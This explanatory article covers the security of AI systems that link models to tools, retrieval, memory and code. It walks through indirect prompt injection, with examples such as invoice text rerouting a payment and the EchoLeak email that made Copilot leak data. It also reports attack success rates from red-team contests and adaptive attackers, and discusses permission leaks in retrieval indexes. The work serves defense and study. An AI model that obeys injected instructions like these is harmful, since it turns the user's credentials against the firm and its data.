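# Security and inspectability of AI systems that connect foundation models to tools, data and code execution

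## What are the layers between a foundation model and its user?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, usually a language model, that other software calls. In its simplest form it takes in text and returns text. Few people use one on its own. Between the model and its user there is normally a stack of ordinary software that looks up documents, keeps notes, passes requests to other programs, runs code and holds credentials, often on a cloud company's machines. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025) calls such an assembly a compound AI system, defined, following Zaharia et al. (2024), as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. The usual components are retrievers, agents, tools and orchestrators. Developers add them because a model alone falls short on tasks that need memory or current facts, according to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated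 Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025).

The security of such a system depends on what people, including unauthorized users, could make it do. Its inspectability depends on what a given party can find out about which parts it has, what it did on a particular day, and why. A system can easily have one without the other. An assistant that can only write drafts, and keeps no record of how it produced them, is fairly safe but nearly opaque. One that logs every step but can also empty the company's bank account is easy to inspect but unsafe.

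### From text to action

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to read a supplier's invoice, compare it with the firm's ledger, and draft a payment. A foundation model alone can only explain how a person might do this. It has neither the invoice nor the ledger, and its output is text that has no effect until another program acts on it.

The first addition is the orchestration layer, the software that assembles the model's input, acts on its output and decides what runs next. For each step, it assembles the context, which is all the text and other data the model receives. Here the context would include the developer's standing instructions (such as which currency the firm uses and how to lay out a draft), the employee's request, the conversation so far, and anything the other layers have supplied. Assembling context this way lets a firm adapt a general model to its own work without retraining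 it, but it also combines text from people with very different levels of authority into one sequence.

Retrieval fetches documents or records and adds them to the context. The assistant can use it to find the invoice in the mail archive and the matching purchase order. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. The paper's system joined a text generator of 400 million parameters to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, the retriever selected a handful of passages, and the generator received them joined to the question. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual recall, the system gave the exact answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the best version of an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from its weights alone.

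Besides accuracy, Lewis and colleagues wanted knowledge that people could inspect and revise, and they showed that swapping the index updated the system's knowledge. Inspectability was therefore one of the early motives for the layered design. Their index was a public encyclopedia, but the invoice assistant searches documents that only some employees may see, and an outsider wrote the most important one.

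Memory carries information from one session to the next. The assistant might have stored a note that this supplier changed its bank account in March, so the employee doesn't have to explain it again. A stored note can enter the model's context months later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

Workflow logic determines the order of steps. In the simplest version, a developer writes a fixed sequence: fetch the invoice, compare, draft, send to a manager. An agent, by contrast, is a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop to complete a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. If the invoice mentions a credit note, an agent may fetch the note even though no developer wrote that step.

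Lee and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Each component $i$ in the system computes an output

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i),$$

where $X_i$ is its input and $\Theta_i$ stands for its settings, which include prompts as well as model weights. A connection from component $i$ to component $j$ is open only when a yes-or-no function $c_{ij}(\tau)$ equals 1, and $\tau$ is the state of affairs so far, including the user's query and the intermediate outputs. The input $X_i$ is then the outputs of all components with an open connection into $i$, joined end to end. It follows that the route through the system can differ from one request to the next while the system itself stays the same, and that what one component puts out can open or close connections further along. A reviewer who has the wiring diagram knows which routes are possible. Which of them this invoice took is a separate fact, and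 somebody has to record it.

Many systems also place filters, or guardrails, before and after the model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) presents these as a way to make safety a property of the system instead of a behavior of the model. In the example, a filter could hold back any draft above a set amount.

A tool call is a structured request from the model that other software carries out. The model outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, the orchestration layer recognizes the output as a tool call, and a connector (software that links the system to an outside service or data source) passes the request on. This lets a model that produces only text look up this morning's ledger balance or create a payment draft in the finance system.

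To make the comparison, the model writes a short program and an execution environment runs it. The environment can be a machine, a container, or a sandbox that isolates the program from everything else. The model uses a program because, according to *Design Methodology*, models cannot reliably perform precise computation. Even if a current model could do the arithmetic correctly, a program is still useful because a colleague can rerun it. But a program can do anything its environment permits, whereas a ledger lookup accepts only a few kinds of argument.

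The assistant needs an identity and credentials before the ledger and the finance system will accept its requests. Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The assistant may use the employee's access or have its own account. Either way, it can work across several systems without asking a person to log in to each.

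The next layer down is the hosting platform. A managed agent platform is a cloud service that hosts agents together with their memory, tools, identities and code execution. It lets a firm with few engineers offer its whole staff an assistant, which employees see as a text box. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) lists what sits below the visible application: frameworks for building pipelines, databases, numerical libraries, the software that schedules work across machines, and then the processors, memory, network links and disks.

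### Who controls the parts

Several organizations have helped produce the draft payment by the time it appears on the screen. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The invoice request crosses one at nearly every step.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Trust boundary in the invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The model's developer | The firm's data goes out to the model; text comes back that software will act on |
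| Context assembly and workflow logic | The firm, or the vendor of the assistant | The employee's request joins the developer's standing instructions |
| Retrieval | The firm runs the index; outsiders write some of the documents | The supplier's invoice enters the context |
| Memory | The firm or the vendor | A note from an old session enters a new one |
| Tools and connectors | The finance software's vendor, or the firm | Arguments go out; descriptions and results come in |
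| Execution environment | The firm or the cloud provider | Code that the model wrote starts to run on ledger data |
| Identity and credentials | The firm's administrators | The finance system accepts a request on the strength of a token |
| Hosting platform | The cloud provider | The firm's data and keys sit on another company's machines |

A bank can remove the first and last boundaries by running a downloadable model on its own hardware. No hosting choice removes the boundary in the retrieval row, because the request requires reading something the supplier wrote, and the supplier (or someone posing as the supplier) has a financial interest in the result. This exposes the system to indirect prompt injection, in which content the system reads contains instructions that the model follows against the user's interest.

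### How the Model Context Protocol connects a model to tools

Developers once had to build a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. In December 2025, it handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation.

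Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application the employee uses. A server offers tools or data. For example, one server might provide access to the mail archive and another to the ledger. The host creates a client for each server, which is software that communicates only with that server.

The client first requests a list of tools from its server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a natural-language description, and a schema that defines the format of the arguments. The host can then add these to the model's context. When the model outputs a call, such as a ledger search with a supplier number and a month, the client sends it to the server. The server runs the call and returns a result, which the host adds to the context before the model continues.

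A tool's description is both documentation and model input. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation affects an agent's behavior by definition, since the agent has to learn from it how to use the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It says only that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an application that never asks for confirmation can still conform.

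The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to keep servers separate. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the others, while the full conversation stays with the host. But the host also combines context from all its clients, so the model can receive text from the invoice and the ledger together, even though the ledger server never sees the invoice and the mail server never sees the ledger. MCP covers the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage the context it is given. Two assistants can therefore both follow MCP fully and handle the invoice's text quite differently.

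The current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, made the protocol stateless, so every request is self-contained and a server no longer remembers a client between messages. If a job takes several steps, the server can return a handle, such as a draft number, which the model passes back in later calls. Anyone who learns the handle could present it, so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use it. MCP's authorization rules cover how the server establishes whose authority is behind the call. Message headers now also include tool names, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the body.

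MCP has spread quickly. The maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software development kits, the libraries used to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports that monthly downloads grew fourfold within the year and counts over 950 servers in the directory for its assistant Claude. Download figures overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Query counts are a better sign of real traffic, though the announcement gives them for only one company. In it, Austin Parker of honeycomb.io says that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on the company's service each month.

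The standard's own text treats the connections as risky. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), attributes MCP's power to "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and leaves developers who build on the protocol to manage the risks.

### Five ideas from computer security

Much of the vocabulary for those consequences is older than language models. Christodorescu and colleagues take least privilege and complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems and apply them, along with several related ideas, to agents.

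The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. Engineers like to keep these parts small and predictable, such as a hardware setting that stops the processor from running data as code. A language model is neither small nor predictable, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a check that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests still leaves an attacker the other 1 percent to exploit. In a payment system, the model is in the trusted computing base if its judgment is the only safeguard against paying a forged invoice, but not for that purpose if the finance system requires a manager's signature for every payment.

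Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. An assistant handling a supplier's invoice should be able to read that invoice and the supplier's ledger entries and create a draft, but not release money. The developer of a conventional app can set permissions in advance, but an agent's task is unknown until the employee types it, so the right permissions are hard to specify beforehand.

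Under complete mediation, the system checks every access rather than relying on an earlier approval. The finance system would check the assistant's right to change a draft on the tenth call just as it did on the first. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against the common shortcut of evaluating permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

A program becomes a confused deputy when a requester with less authority gets it to misuse its own. For example, a supplier cannot write to a firm's ledger, but the firm's AI assistant might be able to, so the supplier could reach the ledger indirectly through invoice text that influences the assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that tool servers have the same problem when they use their own credentials to act for many callers.

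Information-flow control means labeling data by origin and secrecy and enforcing rules on where data with each label may go. Under such rules, the system could not email the ledger's contents to the supplier, and it could not pay an account number taken from the invoice until that number matched the firm's own records. Unlike the other rules, which limit who may do something, information-flow control tracks the data itself. This suits a system whose parts constantly copy text into one another's inputs.

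The Australian Signals Directorate's guide includes an invented case that resembles the invoice request. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because the agent's trusted account carried out every action, so the organization detects the attack late. Since the log shows the same account name for honest and fraudulent payments, an investigator would need a trace, a linked record of the steps the system took to handle one request, that leads from the payment back to the tool whose output triggered it.

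## Why can text the system reads change what it does?

The supplier's invoice reaches the model in the same form as the employee's request, as part of the one sequence that the orchestration layer assembles. Software cuts that sequence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token,

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

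picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Every earlier token can influence the result, whoever wrote it. If a sentence in the invoice concerns where to send the money, its tokens enter the calculation exactly as the employee's do.

Developers label each part of the text a model reads, and they train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text that a tool returns. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. But the labels are also tokens, and they work because the model has seen many examples of which labeled text should be followed and which should not. What it learned can fail on a case that does not resemble those examples.

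Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years an attacker could type SQL into a web form and have the database run it. The fix was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, that this fix can't be applied inside a language model, because there is no distinction there between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

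The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly worried about users typing mischievous prompts into a chatbot. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker need not interact with the system. The paper demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and compared the effect to running an outsider's code. Those systems could do little beyond chat and search, but agents now hold credentials and call tools. According to David C, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let outsiders extract a firm's data without any user clicking anything.

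### Instructions the user wants the agent to find

Training the model never to act on instructions it finds in documents, an obvious remedy, would also break the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that prompt injection is an unwelcome consequence of a feature they call dynamic instruction following, in which an agent adjusts its task based on what it reads. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent discovers that the entry depends on another one and summarizes both, which serves the user better even though nobody told it to. Tool descriptions depend on the same ability, as do the add-on packages of written guidance that users now install in their agents.

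For the invoice assistant, a line saying that a credit note applies is useful. A line saying that the supplier has changed banks may also be useful, or it may be fraud, and the wording can be identical in both cases. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference depends on where the text came from and how far it changes what the assistant does. Neither is a property of the sentence itself, so a filter that examines only the sentence lacks much of the information it needs to decide.

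They compare the situation to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it runs. Nearly every web page does this. The page's owner includes scripts from advertisers and other third parties, and the browser runs them on the visitor's machine. This would be reckless if the browser did not impose limits. It accepts scripts only from addresses that the page's policy allows, and it can check a file's fingerprint to see whether a script has changed since the developer approved it. The same-origin policy restricts which data a script may read, and a frame can isolate third-party content from the rest of the page.

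Loading scripts into a web page is tolerable because each script comes from an explicit address over an authenticated connection and runs in a sandbox. Agents lack both safeguards. An instruction in an agent's context may have come from a document that quotes an email that quotes a web page, so its source is hard to establish. Once the model has read the instruction, no firm sandbox confines it. The nearest equivalent is the instruction hierarchy, which holds only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a web page has an owner who chose which scripts to load, whereas an agent starts from a vague request and is supposed to find the rest of its instructions along the way. Dynamic loading remains a concern even in conventional computing, which has better tools for controlling it, and Android discourages app developers from using it.

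### How often attacks succeed on current models

If a model's design does not guarantee that it separates instructions from data, its resistance to injected instructions has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

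Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report dated September 1, gives the results. An attacker with one try succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and one with 15 tries 1.0 percent. Opus 5, another recent Claude model, stood at 0.4 and 4.8 percent. Among other companies' models the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave way 9.2 percent of the time within 15 tries, and most fell between 24 and 53 percent. (Anthropic announced the next version ten weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures describe a model one step behind the newest.)

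OpenAI's figures show that attacks typed directly to the model now almost never work, but attacks placed in text it reads sometimes still do. The company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, a failure rate a few hundred times higher for the indirect form, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in August's results for an earlier model.

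Tests from outside the large laboratories give higher attack success rates, mostly for older or cheaper models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark released in October, attackers compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4 percent when fixed rules did. Newer and more capable models did not reliably do better. Attackers compromised the small GPT-5-Nano less often (8.4 percent) than both GPT-5 (26.3 percent) and the later GPT-5.4 (12.6 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest rates, 3.2 percent, because a spending limit cut its runs short. This left it less time to do harm, so the rate is not evidence that it resists attacks.

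Two tests from November suggest that training has dealt best with crude attacks, the ones that look least like ordinary work. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models turn into compliance records. The injections succeeded more than 83 percent of the time on average against three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and attempts to extract data succeeded only 2 percent of the time, so subtler attacks must account for most of its average. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) concentrates on such attacks, which alter the user's task instead of replacing it. Their success rate ranged from 11.1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent on DeepSeek V3.1. Marking the untrusted text as untrusted, a common defense, lowered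 those rates only to 8.1 and 22.1 percent.

### Attackers who adapt

All these benchmarks replay attacks prepared beforehand, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). They tuned their attacks to each defense, using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

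Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that searching for attacks works on language models because the models turn text into points in a continuous space, whereas a conventional program accepts a discrete, clearly bounded set of instructions. In a continuous space, an optimizer can move in small steps toward an input that looks harmless but causes a violation.

Anthropic cites the study by Nasr and colleagues as a reason to distrust fixed benchmarks, and its card includes a harsher test. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, combines search with reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then tested it on the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. A first version succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87 percent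 of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, which had done very well on the benchmark, 90.93 percent of attempts succeeded.

These figures are for the models without Anthropic's prompt injection probes, detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 fell to 12.80 percent. Results also vary greatly with the kind of work. When the model operated a computer through its screen instead of writing code, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts.

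Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. In the coding tests, these classifiers passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They passed on about 64 percent of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests are not a fair sample, because the classifiers selected them and may well have sent the most dangerous ones to the older model, so the result does not show that Fable 5.1 is close to immune. Customers get the models and classifiers together, and in that combination a safeguard against misuse seems to have weakened the defense against injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

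Comparisons between companies need still more care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test on 85 recorded agent sessions and warns that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models. Replaying a session on a different model can also produce behavior unrelated to the attack.

### What repetition does to a small rate

A success rate of 1 percent sounds like a nuisance. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

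$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ attempts fail. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, it is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting in. If $p$ falls to 0.001, that chance drops to about 10 percent after 100 attempts, but returns to 63 percent after 1,000. When $p$ is small, a tenfold improvement in the model therefore means the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is useful when attempts are hard to make, but adds little protection when the attacker only has to send more emails.

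The assumption of independence rarely holds. Anthropic's tables give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that broke, so the formula can be checked against them. The table below shows this comparison for the first version of Shade, with every model reasoning before it answered. The last column applies the formula to the average rate, with $n = 200$.

| Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Scenarios the formula predicts |
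|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.30% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that 4 percent of attempts succeed in one scenario out of four, and none succeed in the rest. The average is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken about 25 percent of the scenarios, while the formula predicts 63 percent. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in the year, also showed success rising more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that in computer use a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula makes success almost certain within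 25 attempts, but the figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent.

This is somewhat reassuring for operators of average deployments, but not for those whose deployments are easy to attack, because they face a success rate well above the published mean. Other departures from independence favor the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure raises $p$ over successive attempts, so a formula with a constant $p$ understates the danger. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. Anthropic notes in its card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number of compromised agents is one. But if all thousand run the same model with the same settings, their failures will tend to be correlated, and the likelier outcomes are that none or many are compromised.

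Repeated attempts can expose an attacker. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. This helps only operators who record those failures. An attacker who emails a thousand inboxes may also be reaching a thousand different operators, each of whom sees only one odd email.

### Can training fix it?

David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will fully fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. His argument rests on how models are built, so a lower attack success rate does not refute it. Models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and developers try to impose one by training models to favor instructions over data, marking the data and detecting attacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy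 by making it check whose request it is serving, but the model would have to do that check itself, and it is the part that gets confused. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit.

The laboratories can reply that the rate is what customers experience, and that it has fallen a long way. In February it was 78.6 percent for Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Shade, again with 200 attempts at each scenario, broke 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios on Fable 5.1. The two attackers may not have been equally strong, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Anthropic also uses a second classifier on outgoing actions to stop dangerous tool calls that the probes on incoming text failed to prevent. In a web browsing test with both in place, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 29 without them. The learned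 classifiers are not lists of phrases, so David C's objection to blocking only partly applies to them.

Anthropic also argues, fairly, that its coding test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because the attacker trains on the test's own scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. The browsing test instead favors the defender, because testers developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not tune them to the two classifiers. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, but an attacker who could practice against both together would look for a single text that gets past both.

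Much of the disagreement is about what to count. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the success rate of attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The success rate is the relevant measure for a firm worried about stray hostile text on the web, and it supports the laboratories' position. If a firm's supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, has money to gain and time to practice, the number of broken scenarios is more relevant. David C advises such a firm to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If the firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the task may not be a good one for a language model.

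## How does a retrieval layer decide who may see what?

A model cannot reveal a document that never entered its context, so retrieval is a natural place for the kind of safeguard David C recommends, one that holds even when a prompt injection succeeds. File servers have long done the basic check. They keep an access control list of the users and groups who may read each document, and consult it whenever somebody opens the file. But an AI assistant usually searches a copy of the document instead of opening the file.

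### What happens to permissions on the way into the index

Suppose the firm keeps its invoices, contracts and payroll records in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. An indexer reads every file, splits the text into chunks and copies them into a separate database. A small model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When the employee asks about a supplier, the system embeds the question too, finds the nearest chunks, drops those the employee may not read, and adds the rest to the context.

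The indexer has to read everything it might later serve to anyone. Microsoft's guide to indexing SharePoint for Azure AI Search, its search service, requires permissions granted to the application rather than to a user. The broad setting gives the application full control of every site. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends a narrower setting that covers only selected sites. Either way, a single account can read the payroll folder, and the employee's access limits exist only as data in the index.

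That arrangement fails badly if the application doesn't identify the user making the query. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application that supplied its own key but no user token. An application that didn't check for the token could have shown payroll records to any employee, which would have made it a confused deputy. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a query without a user token now returns only documents open to everyone.

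Splitting documents into chunks can also lose their permissions. Each permission applies to a whole document, but a search returns chunks, so the indexer must copy the document's permissions onto every chunk. Some of the indexer's optional processing features do not copy permissions, and a firm that uses one gets an index with no document-level permissions.

Copied permissions also go out of date. If a manager removes a group of contractors from the payroll folder, SharePoint refuses them access, but the index still holds the old list. Earlier previews of Microsoft's indexer captured permissions only when it first read a file. Since the May 2026 preview, it picks up changes to a file's own permissions on its next run. It still misses changes to permissions that files inherit from a folder, library or site until an administrator orders a refresh. Microsoft warns that until then the index "serves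 stale ACL data". Files in SharePoint inherit permissions by default, so the indexer probably misses the more common kind of change.

Even an up-to-date copy of the permissions is incomplete. The indexer does not support guest users or links that anyone in the organization can open, so some people will fail to find files they are entitled to read. It also ignores SharePoint's information management policies, which can let people find files they are not entitled to read. For firms that need the full set of rules, Microsoft recommends leaving the permissions in SharePoint and querying it directly.

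### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose an employee may read 20 percent of the documents that match a question, and the system is meant to give the model 10. The simplest design fetches the 10 best matches and then discards those the employee may not read. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) calls this post-filtering. If permission is unrelated to rank, an average of $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ documents remain, and the chance that none remain is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. In those cases the model receives no documents, even though the firm holds matching ones that the employee may read.

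The usual remedy is to fetch $k/s$ candidates when the system needs $k$ documents and a share $s$ survives the filter. Here that means fetching $10/0.2 = 50$. On average 10 of them survive, but by chance fewer than 10 survive about 44 percent of the time.

The system also needs the value of $s$, which varies with the question. Amanbayev and colleagues distinguish the share of the whole collection that passes a filter from the share that passes among the query's nearest neighbors. An accounts clerk might be able to read 20 percent of the firm's files, including nearly all the invoices but almost none of the files about salaries. Retrieving 50 candidates is far more than necessary for a question about invoices, but perhaps 2 percent of the documents nearest to a question about salaries are readable, so the clerk could read only about one of the 50.

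Filtering first avoids the shortfall, because the system works out which chunks the employee may read and then returns the best 10 among those. One drawback is slower search. Many vector databases store chunks as a graph in which each chunk links to its neighbors, and a search follows the links toward chunks that better match the question. The path to a permitted chunk can run through forbidden ones, which the search must visit even though it leaves them out of the results.

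Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, put a price on searching an index that mixes readable and forbidden chunks:

$$\text{cost} = a \log |I| + b\,\lambda e + c.$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of chunks in the index, $e$ is the number of candidates the search normally tracks, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the operator measures. The factor $\lambda$ is the size of the index divided by the size of the part that the user's role may read. If a role may read 20 percent of the index, $\lambda$ is 5 and the middle term grows fivefold, while at 1 percent it grows a hundredfold.

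A separate index for each role removes that overhead, and a forgotten filter can no longer expose another role's files. But it requires a copy of each shared document for every role that can read it. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate indexes took 27 times the storage of a single one. The paper's design, which duplicates only some documents, answered queries up to six times faster than post-filtering while using 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues report speedups of roughly 8 to 43 times over HoneyBee when each query comes from a single role. They also found that post-filtering a single shared index is more efficient when a role can read most of the collection. These compromises can leave forbidden chunks in an index that a role searches, so they still depend on a working filter.

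Filtering after the search is a security weakness because the search has already returned forbidden text when the check runs. If the check sits in the application's own code, one query path without it is enough to leak that text. Users may also infer that hidden documents match their query if they get two results where ten are usual. Filtering first keeps forbidden text out of the results, but it relies on permissions stored in the index. These can be stale, as described above, so a contractor removed from the payroll folder yesterday may still be able to retrieve its contents.

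The loss of quality is harder to see, because an answer based on two documents can read as fluently as one based on ten. Amanbayev and colleagues found that pgvector, a widely used extension of the PostgreSQL database, often used an approximate search where an exact scan would have found every permitted match in about the same time. Han and colleagues point out that in a hospital, missing one record the user is allowed to see can change a treatment decision.

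### Asking the source again

A retrieval layer can work around stale permissions by filtering on the copied list first and then checking each remaining document with the source system. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes this arrangement in Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, a retrieval service, and AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) announced the same for Amazon's workplace assistant in April. The live check works with SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence, but not with files in Amazon's S3 storage, for which the customer writes the permission list.

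The second check can only remove documents. It removes a file from the results of a contractor who lost access yesterday, but a new colleague who gained access this morning still won't see the file, because the first filter has already dropped it. AWS's *Document-level access controls* gives a typical delay of about two minutes before the second check reflects a change in SharePoint.

AWS says the feature is "not a security boundary". The service accepts the user identity supplied by the application without verifying it, and it identifies people by email address. If a firm gives a departed manager's address to a new hire, the new hire has the manager's permissions under the copied lists. AWS makes the firm responsible for catching this, with the live check as a backup.

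When a check fails, the service withholds the document. This protects the payroll records but can mislead the employee. AWS warns that a misconfigured permission produces no error during retrieval, only fewer results or none. An assistant that receives nothing may report that the firm has no contract with the supplier. Administrators can now investigate such cases with API calls that AWS introduced in September, which show a document's full permission list and test whether a particular user can read it (*Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support*, 2026). Azure AI Search lets a developer with special rights run a query that ignores permissions. This helps find the fault, but the right to run such queries is worth guarding.

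### Files that too many people could already read

Every mechanism so far relies on the source system's permissions being right, and often they aren't. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced its Copilot assistant in 2023, customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and much of their security came from obscurity. A salary spreadsheet that everyone in the firm could open did little harm while nobody knew where it was. An assistant that searches by meaning finds it for any employee who asks about pay, and the permission filter lets it through because the employee has the right to read it.

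The place to fix this is the source system. Redmond advises firms to tighten access to stored files, secure confidential ones, and limit which information AI can reach. He says they have far better tools for this than they did in 2023. The problem also affects more people now. Microsoft reported this summer that over 30 million people have paid Copilot licenses, which Redmond puts at nearly 7 percent of Microsoft 365 users.

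### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak flaw let data leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot even though the permissions contained no mistake. Aim Security found it in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, retrieval could add the email to the context alongside the firm's own files. Instructions in the email could then make Copilot include confidential material in its answer in a form that sent it to the attacker's server.

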